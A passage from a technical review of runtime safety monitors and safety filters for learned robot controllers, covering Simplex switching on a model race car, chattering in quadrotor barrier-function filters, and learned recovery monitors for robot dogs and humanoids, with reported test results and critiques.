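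The first 10% of model uncertainty caused almost no loss with the exact position and a loss of four percentage points with the estimated one. The large losses came at higher uncertainty. The fitted model matched recorded drives closely, so the upper end of the uncertainty range is probably best read as a stress test. The experiment also measures only the losses from caution, since Musau and colleagues don't report how many collisions the larger sets prevented.

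Uncertainty about the other cars mattered less. It greatly enlarged their predicted paths, but this affected the monitor only when another car was close.

### The narrow track

The tests on the physical car come from an earlier paper, *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, in which Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tried four learned policies. Two learned by imitation, one from camera images and one from laser distances. The other two used reinforcement learning to cover as much track as possible. All four were trained only in simulation. The monitor was the same except that it considered only stationary obstacles and returned control to the learned policy after 25 passed checks instead of 30.

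The table gives the share of time for which each policy was in control on a track without obstacles.

| Learned policy | Simulated, 0.5 m/s | Physical, 0.5 m/s | Simulated, 1 m/s | Physical, 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, camera | 94% | 12% | 79% | 10% |
| Imitation, laser | 99% | 24% | 95% | 14% |
| Reinforcement learning, neural network | 50% | 26% | 11% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning, linear | 69% | 21% | 50% | 24% |

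Musau and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the policies' poor transfer from simulation to reality, but mainly to the size of the track. The simulated track was at least 2 m wide, while the physical one, which had to fit into a laboratory, was mostly less than 1 m wide.

The track's width matters so much because a sharp turn quickly carries the car far to the side. The car's axles are 45 cm apart, and one of the policies could turn the wheels by up to 34°. In the car's model, holding that angle at 1 m/s turns the car at about 1.5 radians per second and moves it about 0.6 m to the side in one second. On the centre line of the simulated track, the wall is at least 1 m away, so this command passes. On most of the physical track, the wall is less than half a metre away, so the same command triggers the backup, even if the policy would have straightened the wheels a tenth of a second later.

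The car had no collisions in 80 physical runs. But the backup, a slow gap-follower, was driving 74% to 91% of the time, so the result mainly concerns the backup and is weak evidence that the monitor can keep a learned policy safe while the policy is driving. Musau and colleagues set no limit on needless takeovers, unlike designers of ground-collision avoidance for fighter aircraft.

They propose a monitor that predicts how the policy would change its steering during the second, instead of holding one command fixed. This is difficult for the camera-based policy because the monitor would have to generate the images the camera would see from each predicted position.

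### The collisions that remained

In simulation, where the policies drove more, the switching did not stop every crash. Across 12 combinations of speed, traffic and obstacles, with five one-minute runs of each, the totals in the later paper were:

| Primary controller | Runs with a collision, alone | Runs with a collision, with switching |
|---|---|---|
| Camera-based policy | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
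| Line-follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap-follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

With switching, the camera-based policy still crashed in four of five runs at 1.5 m/s with two cars and obstacles, but it never crashed with three cars. Each figure is uncertain because there were only five runs per setting, but the overall reduction in crashes is large.

The gap-follower's ten collisions all happened at 0.5 m/s with two cars on the track. In that setting, it crashed in all ten runs with switching but had no collisions on its own, with or without obstacles. Musau and colleagues write that switching meaningfully reduced the collisions of both the gap-follower and the camera-based policy, which is true of the policy but not of the gap-follower's total. They do not discuss or explain the ten crashes.

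They acknowledge that nobody had verified the backup. They chose the gap-follower because it is simple and good at avoiding obstacles, and they assumed that it was safe. The reachable set is proven to cover everything the model car could do, but the system as a whole has no proof of safety. The monitor predicts only where the primary's command leads and never checks whether the backup could save the car, so it can hand over control when a crash is already unavoidable. It does not calculate which states are recoverable, in the sense of the original Simplex architecture, and relies on a one-second horizon instead.

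This explains why a longer horizon helped. The earlier paper reports 93 collisions in 1,440 simulated runs with six traffic cones, 53 of them at 1.5 m/s with the two policies trained by imitation. Musau and colleagues note that the simulator's friction differs from the real floor's and that the simulated car needs a longer horizon to be safe. When they lengthened it, the collisions stopped. The later paper reports the same result in traffic and adds that the backup was in control for much more of the time with the longer horizon, but it doesn't give a figure.

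The extra use of the backup is to be expected, because a set that extends further ahead touches more walls. The assumption that the steering stays fixed also becomes less realistic over a longer time, and the boxes accumulate excess over more steps.

### A stored escape plan instead of a verified backup

In the Black-Box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues, the backup doesn't have to be proven safe because the machine always keeps a checked escape path. At each step, the backup supplies a list of commands meant to follow the primary's next command and bring the machine to a safe state, such as a standstill. The monitor simulates the primary's command followed by this list. If the whole path is clear, the primary's command goes through and the new list replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the machine follows the stored list.

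With this approach, if the gap-follower planned a turn into a cone, the race car's monitor would reject that plan and the car would carry out the older one instead of crashing. The primary would also lose control only when no escape had been found, rather than whenever holding its present steering for a second would lead to a wall. This might well have given the policies more time in control on the narrow track, though nobody has reported trying it there.

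The guarantee would still depend on the predictions for the other cars. A rival that swerves could block a stored plan that was clear when the monitor checked it. Mehmood and colleagues demonstrated the method only in simulation, with groups of robots that had to keep apart and F-16 aircraft that had to avoid the ground.

### A pendulum and a rover

More recent studies on physical machines have used simpler tests that need much less computing. Nesti and colleagues run two operating systems on one chip to keep the policy from disturbing the backup. They tried this design on a pendulum that a motor must keep upright and on a four-wheeled rover.

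For the pendulum, they calculated an ellipsoid of recoverable states in advance, the older method that Sha used. The monitor computes one number, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The backup takes over at 1 and returns control to the learned policy at 0.1. Because the number grows with the square of the distance, 0.1 is about a third of the way to the edge. In the run they describe, a push sent the pendulum towards a fall while the learned policy was in control, the backup steadied it, and the learned policy resumed.

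The monitor checks only the current state, although Nesti and colleagues point out that a guarantee requires a prediction one step ahead. They left out the prediction to save time and relied on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true recoverable region. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest trip from the sensors through the neural network and back took 3.98 milliseconds of the system's 4-millisecond period.

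A policy trained in simulation drove the rover along a 20 m course through a corridor about 2 m wide. The safety layer has three zones around the rover. It cuts the speed to 1.5 and then 1 m/s in the outer two, and in the innermost it stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. The outer zones work like a crude safety filter and the inner one like a latched takeover.

Nesti and colleagues had the same problem with walls as the race car, and they solved it by manually making the side zones smaller. Larger zones would have caused many false stops in the narrow corridor. They justify the smaller zones by noting that the rover can still avoid a collision at 1 m/s, the policy's top speed. But that limit is a property of the neural network, which their design otherwise treats as untrustworthy. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's commands, the rover began to weave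 and the outer zones slowed it repeatedly, though it still finished the course without a safety stop.

In another run, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. Nesti and colleagues recorded no false or missed stops, but they do not say how many runs they made.

### Switching among several backups

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, tested a monitor that can choose between two backup controllers. Their robot is a wheeled prototype for delivering parcels along pavements, and it must stay within 1 m of its planned path. One backup drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers sooner.

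They moved the slow computation to the design stage. For each backup, they divided the possible states into small cells, each covering a range of distances from the path and a range of headings. They then computed reachable sets to find the cells from which the backup always returns the robot to the path without crossing the 1 m limit. They did this separately for different bends, because a robot that can recover on a gentle left-hand curve may not be able to on a sharp right-hand one. This took about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop. While the robot drives, the monitor only looks up whether the robot's predicted state lies in a safe cell for the bends just ahead. The lookup took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, within the 50 milliseconds between checks.

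The primary stays in control as long as at least one backup could recover from the predicted state. Once a backup is driving, the monitor may switch to another only if it has a shorter worst-case recovery time, which limits the number of swaps in each recovery. Control returns to the primary when the robot is inside a small region around the path where each backup is known to keep it.

In simulations that matched the model exactly, predicting one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. Jäger and colleagues reversed the primary's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never crossed the limit. With both backups, the monitor could wait until the robot was 44 cm from the path on average, compared with 41 and 39 cm with each backup alone.

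The physical robot needed a much longer prediction. Jäger and colleagues drove it in circles, introduced 5 to 10 steering faults in each setting, and repeated the test with different prediction lengths. Added up over all their settings, the results were:

| Prediction | Takeovers | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
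| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The model omits wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. A longer prediction makes up for this by making the system switch earlier. Like the race car's horizon, the prediction's extra length is a margin that the engineers tuned by experiment. Jäger and colleagues want to replace this margin by including the slip and delay in the design-stage calculation.

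All three violations at 0.5 seconds happened when the car had both backups rather than just one. Jäger and colleagues trace them to switching directly to the faster backup during a recovery. Adding a second backup therefore let the primary drive a little further from the path but reduced the margin.

The robot also had some false interventions. In one, the backup took over for a single check because the planner had redrawn the path and the curve ahead seemed to jump. The monitor estimates each bend from nearby points on the path. Using few points lets noise trigger the backup, but using many can make the monitor underestimate a sharp turn and miss a danger. On the physical robot, Jäger and colleagues used many points to avoid false interventions.

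Finally, they let a learned policy drive, a neural network trained to imitate a person steering the robot by hand. With both backups available and a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds, it completed three runs of an urban test track. The backups took over three times in total, for about a second or less each, and the robot stayed within 42 cm of its path. This count excludes takeovers at the start and end of the course, which Jäger and colleagues attribute to breaks in the planned path. They report no runs of the policy alone, so it is unclear whether it needed the three takeovers.

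## Quadrotors with safety filters that chatter

Some safety filters have made quadrotors (drones with four rotors) shake, though in theory a filter changes commands smoothly and so avoids chattering. In one set of flights, a filter made a palm-sized Crazyflie 2.0 swing back and forth near its position limits by 16.3 cm on average. A redesigned filter reduced the swing to 3.6 cm.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, describe both filters and how the chattering starts. Their flights used a conventional primary controller, and they tested learned policies only in simulation.

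### The cycle at the boundary

Their filter is a *predictive safety filter*. It plans a short sequence of commands, covering the next 0.4 seconds in the flight tests, instead of using a control barrier function. The plan has to keep the drone within its limits and end in a region where a simple controller can hold it safely for as long as necessary. It must meet both requirements for any model error up to a known bound. Among all such plans, the filter picks the one whose first command is closest to the primary controller's, sends that command to the drone and plans again at the next step.

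If a safe plan exists at the start, one exists after every step, because the filter can drop the command it has just used and add one from the simple controller to the end of the plan. The stored escape path in the Black-Box Simplex architecture works in a similar way.

This filter tests each command separately and has no return condition. If the primary controller is steering towards a point beyond the limit, its commands pass until one would leave the drone with no safe plan. The filter then slows the drone or turns it back, so the primary's next command can pass, and the cycle repeats as it did for the robot at the wall.

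The filter also tends to intervene late and with large corrections, because it minimises only the correction to the next command. It does not make a small correction now to prevent a large one half a second later, so it leaves the command unchanged until the safety constraint requires a change.

Chattering can undermine the filter's safety guarantee. Engineers fit the drone's model, and measure its error, on recorded flights. If the filter sends commands that change much faster than any in those flights, the real error may exceed the measured bound, and the drone may cross a safety limit despite the proof that it cannot. Large corrections add to the problem because they can also take the drone outside the conditions that the model describes. *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) notes that abrupt changes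 can also demand more than the motors can deliver.

### Measuring chattering

Before 2023, according to Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, researchers had described chattering only in words. They proposed four measurements:

- the total size of the corrections over a flight;
- the size of the largest correction;
- the number of steps on which the filter changed the command by more than a set tolerance, 10% in their tests;
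- the rate of change of the command.

The rate of change is the most direct sign of chattering. With *u* for the command and Δt for the time between steps, it is

√( Σ ‖(u_k − u_(k−1)) / Δt‖² )

where the sum runs over all steps *k* of the flight. Engineers can also calculate it for a flight without a filter, which shows how much of the jerkiness the filter added.

In the test, the Crazyflie had to fly back and forth along a line, following a smooth wave that reached 1.5 m on either side of the centre. The filter had to keep it within 0.75 m of the centre and below 0.5 m/s. The wave called for twice that distance and nearly twice that speed, so the primary controller ran into the limits on every pass. The filter ran 25 times a second, and cameras around the room measured the drone's position. The team flew each version of the filter five times. The averages were:

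| Filter | Rate of change of the command | Total correction | Largest correction | Steps corrected, out of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | – | – | – |
| Minimises the next correction only | 30.3 | 2.96 m | 0.46 m | 76 |
| Same, with a penalty on changes in the command | 15.9 | 2.67 m | 0.44 m | 299 |
| Minimises the next 2 corrections | 23.2 | 2.89 m | 0.45 m | 81 |
| Minimises the next 5 | 13.7 | 2.51 m | 0.42 m | 175 |
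| Minimises the next 10 | 6.2 | 2.03 m | 0.30 m | 194 |

The corrections are in metres because the command was a target position, which the drone's own flight controller followed. The ordinary filter made the command change almost 12 times as fast as it did without a filter. The ten-step filter cut that rate by 80%, but it was still more than twice the unfiltered rate.

The last column shows why the intervention rate is a poor way to compare filters. The ordinary filter changed the command on 15% of steps and the ten-step filter on 39%, but the ordinary filter's corrections were larger in total and shook the drone.

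### Minimising ten corrections instead of one

The ten-step filter has the same safety rules as the ordinary one and differs only in what it minimises. At each step it first simulates the primary controller on the drone's model to estimate its next ten commands. It then chooses the safe plan that minimises

Σ 0.85^j · ‖u_primary,j − u_j‖², for j = 0 to 9

where u_primary,j is the command that the primary would send *j* steps from now and u_j is the planned one. The factor 0.85^j reduces the weight of later corrections, since the simulation becomes less reliable further ahead. The tenth correction counts about a quarter as much as the first.

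Squaring the corrections penalises one large correction more than several small ones. One correction of 4 units has a penalty of 16, while four corrections of 1 unit have a total penalty of 4. The filter therefore starts slowing the drone early and gently, which is why it corrects more steps, each by a smaller amount.

The filter has to run the primary controller many times in simulation, which is easy with a neural network but impossible with a human pilot. Each plan also takes longer to compute, by 7% for two steps, 22% for five and 60% for ten in simulation. A wrong forecast of the primary controller's commands does not affect safety, because every plan still has to satisfy the same limits.

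The drone did not get close to its position limits under either filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues attribute this to the large error of the drone's model and the strict speed limit. The ten-step filter stops the shaking but doesn't let the drone fly closer to the limits.

The tests with learned policies used a simulated cart that balances a pole. The team trained two policies with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms and compared them with a conventional controller, starting each from ten positions where it broke the limits at least five times without a filter. The new filter lowered the rate of change of the command by up to 73% and the largest correction by up to 52%. The ordinary filter chattered even though the cart's model was very accurate, so a better model alone doesn't solve the problem.

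### Commands held between checks

Filters based on control barrier functions can also chatter for other reasons. The proof behind the barrier condition assumes that the filter updates the command continuously, but a real filter updates it at a fixed rate and holds each command until the next update, while the machine keeps moving.

The robot approaching a wall shows what can go wrong. Its filter limits the speed to α·d, where *d* is the distance to the wall and α is the gain. If the robot holds that speed for a time Δt, the distance at the next check is

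d_next = d · (1 − α·Δt)

With a gain of 1 per second and ten checks a second, the distance shrinks by 10% at each check and never reaches zero. With a gain of 15, the distance is multiplied by −0.5 at each check. A robot 10 cm from the wall ends up 5 cm past the wall's position at the next check, then 2.5 cm in front of it, then past it again. A higher gain makes the filter interfere less but requires it to run faster.

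Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, work out how much margin a fixed rate requires. If the machine's state can change at a rate of at most *F*, and *L* measures how sharply that rate varies from one state to another, the state can drift between checks by at most

(F/L) · (e^(L·Δt) − 1)

which is roughly F·Δt when checks are frequent. The filter can allow for this drift by working with a slightly smaller safe region. The reduction needed grows with the drift and with how abruptly the filtered command changes when the state changes a little. A chattering filter changes its command very abruptly, so the required margin can be larger than the whole safe region. This happened in one of their simulations, even at 10,000 checks a second.

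Small computers on drones usually cannot solve the filter's optimisation that often. Brunke and colleagues found that, at 100 checks a second, the reduced region left the filter with no permitted command at some points. Without the reduction, their improved filter behaved almost as well as at the higher rate, but no longer had a proof. They flew it at 60 checks a second.

### When the barrier stops limiting the command

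Brunke and colleagues' main subject is a fault in the barrier itself. Their simulated example is a vehicle that moves along a line, with position *x* in metres, speed *v* and an acceleration command *u*. The barrier is

h = 1 − x² − 2v²

so the vehicle may go up to 1 m from the centre, or less far if it is moving. The rate of change of *h* is

dh/dt = −2xv − 4vu

The command appears only in the last term, which is zero when the vehicle is at rest. No command then affects dh/dt, and the barrier condition permits all of them, including full acceleration towards the limit. Brunke and colleagues call the filter *inactive* at such a state. It is also inactive at low speeds if the last term is so small that no command the motors can deliver would violate the condition.

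If the filter updated continuously, the condition would take effect again as soon as the vehicle moved, but at a fixed rate the vehicle carries out the bad command until the next check. Suppose the vehicle is at rest 1 m from the centre, on the limit, the primary keeps commanding 1 m/s² outwards, the gain is 2 and the filter runs ten times a second. The first command passes, and a tenth of a second later the vehicle is half a centimetre past the limit and moving outwards at 0.1 m/s. The filter then commands −0.65 m/s², followed by −0.88 m/s² at the next check. By the check after that, the vehicle is moving inwards, so the primary's command passes again. The first six commands are 1, −0.65, −0.88, 1, −0.78 and 1 m/s², and the vehicle hovers about a centimetre outside the limit.

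If a controller keeps steering a vehicle past a position limit, the vehicle ends up at rest at that limit, where this barrier is inactive. Choosing a different single barrier doesn't help. On a graph of speed against position, the safe region here is an oval, and an acceleration command moves the vehicle's point straight up or down. The edge is vertical at the left and right ends of the oval, so there the command moves the point along the edge instead of into or out of the region. Any smooth closed curve has at least one such point. Brunke and colleagues prove that such a point exists for all machines on which a command has the same effect in every state, as long as a single smooth function describes a bounded safe region.

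Llanes, Abate and Coogan point out in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* that a quadrotor can accelerate sideways only by tilting. When it hovers level, its thrust is vertical, so neither more thrust nor a roll command changes its sideways acceleration at that instant. A barrier that depends only on the distance to a wall therefore has no influence whenever the drone is level.

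Brunke and colleagues address the chattering by using two barriers at once. They shift one barrier's oval up and the other's down, and keep the vehicle in the lens-shaped overlap. At the lens's pointed ends, both edges slope, so at least one barrier always limits the command.

The test used a real quadrotor whose conventional controller followed a path that left the permitted range of heights. With one barrier, the drone left the safe region and its commands oscillated. With two barriers, it stayed inside and the oscillation stopped. The paper gives no numerical score for the chattering and doesn't state the number of flights, so the result is only a demonstration.

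The loss of flying space seems small. Based on the published coefficients, the greatest permitted vertical speed falls from about 0.71 to 0.66 m/s. The design work is harder, because engineers have to find two barriers that are never inactive at the same time and never leave the filter without a permitted command. Brunke and colleagues say that for most real machines, engineers can check this only by testing many sample states.

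### Noisy sensors and new scans

Sensor noise can cause chattering even when the barrier is sound. Many drone barriers need the rate of change of a measured distance, and sometimes the rate of change of that rate. Calculating these amplifies fast noise. If the measurement error is a ripple of size *a* and angular frequency ω, its first rate of change has size a·ω and its second a·ω². A 1 mm ripple at 10 cycles per second becomes an error of about 6 cm/s in speed and 4 m/s² in acceleration.

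Malik (2026), in *The Space-Time Transform*, shows that smoothing the measurements before they reach the filter can let the machine cross the boundary, because a smoothed signal lags behind the real one. If the lag is 0.1 seconds and the drone approaches a wall at 2 m/s, the filter works with a distance that is 20 cm too large. Malik instead builds the smoothing into the barrier condition, so that the proof accounts for the lag. His results come only from randomised simulations, in which the filter kept the machine safe in every run and reduced the total variation of the command by more than 99% compared with a conventional barrier.

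When a drone builds its barrier from laser scans, the safe region changes with every scan. A new scan can suddenly put the drone outside the region, and the filter may react as if the drone had violated the safety constraint. Harms, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation*, have the filter adopt a new region only if the drone is inside it. Otherwise the filter keeps the previous region for a short time and uses the drone's velocity to estimate its position there. Keeping the old region is safe as long as the obstacles don't move, but the position estimate gets worse over time.

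In this design, the barrier is a neural network trained in simulation, and the filter can correct commands from any source. The filter ran 20 times a second on a 2.6 kg quadrotor. In a corridor full of obstacles, the team gave the drone a constant command to accelerate forwards at 2 m/s². The filter steered it around the obstacles and stopped it in front of the last one. In a forest, a person tried to fly the drone into trees, and the filter prevented a collision in every attempt the team describes.

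The results were worse in simulation, where between 95% and 99.7% of the runs in each set of 1,000 ended without a collision. The lowest rate came with a 0.1-second delay. The learned barrier also failed its own condition in about 1.1% of the states tested. Harms and colleagues did not measure chattering.

### Four remedies and what they cost

Hysteresis also works for a filter, which can keep correcting the command until the machine is well clear of the limit. This makes the cycle slower but larger. For a drone inspecting a wall up close, a slow swing of half a metre may be worse than a fast one of 16 cm. The policy also spends less time in control, as it did in the race car.

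Engineers can also smooth the command. Smoothing it after the filter is risky because the smoothed command may no longer satisfy the barrier condition. Liu and colleagues make the smoothing part of the system that the filter controls. The actual command *u* follows an internal command ν according to

du/dt = (ν − u) / τ

where τ sets how slowly *u* responds. The filter chooses ν, and the barrier condition covers both the machine and the smoother, so it accounts for the time that *u* needs to change. They also limit how fast *u* may approach its own upper and lower bounds, which puts a ceiling on its rate of change everywhere.

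The only test of this method was a simulation in which a wheeled vehicle had to pass a round obstacle. The commands were smoother than those of a standard barrier filter. But the proof assumes that some ν always satisfies all the conditions at once, and engineers have to tune several more constants to make that true. Small oscillations can also remain.

Another remedy is to penalise the command's rate of change in the optimisation or to set a fixed maximum for it. In the Crazyflie flights, a penalty roughly halved the rate of change, but the filter then corrected 60% of steps, the most of any version, and interfered even when the drone was in no danger. In a simulated test with a fast but safe back-and-forth course, the ordinary and ten-step filters did not change the primary's commands, while the filter with the penalty pulled the cart well off its course.

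Liu and colleagues had less success with a similar penalty. It barely smoothed the commands, and when the vehicle started on a heading only 15° away from the centre of the obstacle, the filter ran out of permitted commands, although the filter without the penalty handled the same start. A fixed maximum on changes to the command has the same drawback in emergencies, when a filter may need to change the command quickly. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues add that engineers would have to tune the maximum carefully, and that it doesn't prevent chattering made up of smaller changes.

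Finally, the filter can blend the commands of the policy and a backup controller:

u = λ·u_policy + (1 − λ)·u_backup

The policy's share of the command, λ, is 1 far from danger and falls towards 0 as the margin shrinks. Because λ changes gradually, the command does too, and the computer doesn't have to solve an optimisation. But the backup begins to affect the machine before it is needed, and blending two good manoeuvres can cause a crash. If the policy steers left around a tree and the backup steers right, an equal blend flies the drone straight into it. Blending works best with a backup that brakes or hovers, because adding braking to the policy's command usually just slows the manoeuvre.

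### Filters at speed and between two drones

At high speed, a filter has to start correcting long before the drone reaches the boundary. A drone flying at 100 km/h with 60 checks a second travels 46 cm between checks, and it needs almost 20 m to stop even when braking at 20 m/s². The Crazyflie, at its limit of 0.5 m/s, moved only 2 cm between checks.

*Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022), by Singletary, Swann and colleagues at Caltech, describes a safety filter that kept a racing drone inside a *geofence*, a virtual boundary in the air, at more than 100 km/h. The primary controller was a remote human pilot. The team defined the barrier through a backup controller instead of writing it down in advance. A state counted as safe if the backup could still keep the drone inside the fence. The whole calculation ran on a 10-gram microcontroller. The filter changed the pilot's commands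 smoothly near the fence and left them alone elsewhere.

Llanes and colleagues applied a similar idea to two 700-gram quadrotors that had to avoid each other. Their backup controller acts as if springs and dampers connected the drones, holding them 1 m apart horizontally and vertically. A hundred times a second, the filter computes the set of states the two drones could reach over the next second under the backup controller, allowing for disturbances. At some moment within that second, the entire set must lie inside a small region where the backup is known to work. The filter changes the primary controller's command only as much as needed to meet this condition.

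Looking a second ahead also solves the problem of the level drone. A roll command has no immediate effect on a drone's sideways acceleration, but it does affect where the drone will be a second later, so the barrier can still constrain the command. The backup controller flies the drones only if the optimisation has no solution, which Llanes and colleagues expect to be rare.

The calculation tracks eight quantities, which describe the drones' speeds, their tilts and the distances between them. The filter represents the reachable set as a box in eight dimensions and evaluates the barrier at all 256 corners. The number of corners doubles with each extra quantity, so the method doesn't extend easily to a large group of drones. To save time, the filter checks only nine moments within the second, most of them close to the moment that mattered at the previous step. On the drones' onboard computers,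 each step typically took 2.5 to 3 of the 10 milliseconds available.

In the 2022 flight test, a conventional controller directed both drones to the same point, and they settled on either side of it without colliding. Llanes and colleagues limited the rate at which the margin Ψ could shrink to 100·Ψ³, which allows only a very slow approach near the boundary. Ψ was still falling gradually when the test ended, so the drones kept more distance than the proof required. The researchers described one flight, confined both drones to a single vertical plane, and did not measure chattering.

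The filter also allowed for only tiny disturbances. The limit for sideways acceleration was 0.0000005 m/s², about a twenty-millionth of gravity, which the slightest draught would exceed. With limits this small, the reachable set is hardly wider than a single predicted path. The flight showed that a small onboard computer can calculate reachable sets for two drones 100 times a second, but it did not test how well the filter works under realistic uncertainty. Wider limits would enlarge the boxes, as they did for the race car, and force the drones to stay further apart.

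## Walking robots with a learned recovery policy

Llanes and colleagues' filter for two drones had to check every corner of an eight-dimensional box. Walking robots have many more quantities to track. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid's state with 69 numbers, and a 69-dimensional box has about 6 × 10²⁰ corners. Ground contact makes the problem harder, because a firm step and a slip can start from almost the same state. Engineers therefore often train a walking robot's backup controller in simulation, and sometimes its monitor too.

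### A robot dog with two policies

He, Zhang and colleagues (*Agile But Safe*, 2024) trained an agile policy and a recovery policy for the Unitree Go1, a small commercial robot dog. Their robot reached 3.1 m/s, while earlier robot dogs that could avoid obstacles mostly stayed below 1 m/s.

The *agile policy* receives a goal position and makes the robot run towards it as fast as possible, avoiding obstacles but not reliably. The *recovery policy* receives a velocity (forwards, sideways and turning) and makes the robot match it quickly. Both policies send target angles to the leg joints. A third network uses the depth camera's images to estimate the distances to obstacles along 11 rays, and a fourth acts as the monitor. He and colleagues trained all four networks in simulation.

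The monitor estimates a *reach-avoid value*, which shows whether the robot would reach its goal without a collision if the agile policy stayed in control. The exact value is zero or negative if it would and positive if it would not. Let ζ(s) be a function of the robot's state that is positive in a collision, and let l(s) be zero or negative at the goal. The value then satisfies

V(s) = max{ ζ(s), min{ l(s), V(s′) } }

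where s′ is the state that follows s under the agile policy.

Suppose the robot needs two steps to reach the goal, *l* falls from 0.4 to 0.1 to −0.2, and ζ stays at −0.5 because no obstacle is near. The value is −0.2 at the goal, and working backwards through the formula gives −0.2 at the start as well. If the robot instead hits a chair at the middle step, where ζ is 0.3, the value is 0.3 both there and at the start, so the monitor can predict the collision one step ahead.

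He and colleagues added a discount factor to make the value easier to learn. Discounting can only raise the exact value, which makes the monitor more cautious. The network's errors can make its estimate too high or too low.

The recovery policy takes over when the estimated value is −ε or higher, where ε is a small positive margin. The monitor then searches for a velocity that brings the robot closer to the goal and is safe according to the value network. The recovery policy follows that velocity. The agile policy resumes as soon as the estimate falls below −ε.

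He and colleagues expect the agile policy to be in control most of the time. But the rule has a single threshold and no minimum time in control for either policy, so it doesn't prevent chattering. The condition for returning control resembles the test by Phan and colleagues, who simulate the policy before handing control back, but here a trained network predicts the outcome.

The value describes the agile policy, so this monitor checks whether the primary controller is on course to fail, rather than whether the backup can still save the machine, as a Simplex monitor does. The robot can therefore cross the threshold when the recovery policy can no longer prevent a collision, as could happen with the race car. The value is also positive if the agile policy would get stuck behind a wall without touching it, so some takeovers may happen when there is no danger.

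On the real robot, He and colleagues report these speeds:

| Setting | Average speed | Peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hall with fixed and moving obstacles | 2.1 m/s | 2.9 m/s |
| Dim corridor with obstacles and people | 1.5 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| Outdoors, with rubbish bins and a grassy slope | 2.3 m/s | 3.0 m/s |

The robot also dodged a swinging leg, a moving pushchair and a person walking in snow. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, where part of the team worked, the tests included people jumping in front of the robot.

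*Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to the 2024 system, built for slippery floors and loads of up to 8 kg. In real-world tests, the successor ran 19.8% faster and had a collision rate 2.36 times lower. This suggests that the 2024 system had trouble when the floor or the load differed from its training, though the ratio does not show either robot's actual collision rate.

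### Predicting whether the backup can recover

Feng and colleagues trained a monitor for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints. The backup is a learned policy that only keeps the robot balanced. The monitor estimates how close the robot would come to standing still and upright within three seconds if the backup took over now. Because this estimate doesn't depend on the primary controller, the same monitor can work with any task policy.

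A learned trigger hands control to the balancing policy if the estimate is too poor or too uncertain. The takeover is latched, so the balancing policy keeps control until the robot is standing still.

Value networks tend to overestimate the value of states that are missing from their training data. To fill these gaps, Feng and colleagues trained another policy to push the simulated robot into states where the monitor's prediction was uncertain but recovery still seemed possible. They ran the balancing policy from those states and added the results to the data. They could not simply place the robot in random poses, because a foot slightly inside the floor corrupts the simulation. After 30 rounds, the monitor recognised 89% of the recoverable states in a test with hard pushes, up from 67%.

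They then tested the complete system in simulation, with 4,096 runs per setting and one push of random length in each run. The "degraded" walking policy had very noisy sensors that sometimes cut out.

| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal | 0.1 s | 0.6% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Normal | 0.2 s | 5.9% | 4.6% | 13.0% |
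| Normal | 0.3 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | none | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.3 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

The monitor helped the degraded policy most, but the backup took over in nearly every run of that policy. With the normal policy, the monitor raised no false alarms when the robot wasn't pushed. During the longest pushes, the backup took over in about 20 of every 100 runs, although only about 12 would have ended in a fall without it. At least 8 of those 20 takeovers were probably unnecessary.

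Feng and colleagues report that the monitor predicted every fall in advance. If that is right, about 44% of the takeovers at the longest pushes still ended in a fall. The researchers attribute these remaining falls mainly to the large random variations in their simulation and expect a physical robot to fall less often. Their test on the real G1 was only a qualitative demonstration.

### Changing the footsteps instead

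In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) argue that learned switching systems such as *Agile But Safe* are vulnerable in situations unlike those in their training. They also object to recovery controllers that ignore the task. In their design, the walking policy stays in control and a filter changes only the instructions it receives.

The walking policy takes a target position for each foot and computes the joint movements. The filter simulates the next five footsteps with a full physics model, and if it predicts no collision, it passes the targets on unchanged. Otherwise, it tries 512 random variations of the planned footsteps in each of three rounds, favouring those that avoid obstacles and still serve the task. The search starts from the original plan, which tends to keep the changes small.

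In simulation, a Unitree Go2, the Go1's successor, had to cross a floor covered with objects such as phones, packages and cables without touching them. With the filter, it touched an obstacle for about 30 time steps per episode. Two conventional filters that modeled the robot as a simple wheeled vehicle allowed more contact and changed the footsteps more.

The filter needs the shape and position of every obstacle in advance. It replans only three times a second, even with a desktop graphics card, so an obstacle moving at 1 m/s travels about 33 cm between plans. It also penalizes collisions heavily instead of strictly forbidding them, and a foot can miss its target. The filter therefore makes collisions rarer but does not guarantee that none occur.

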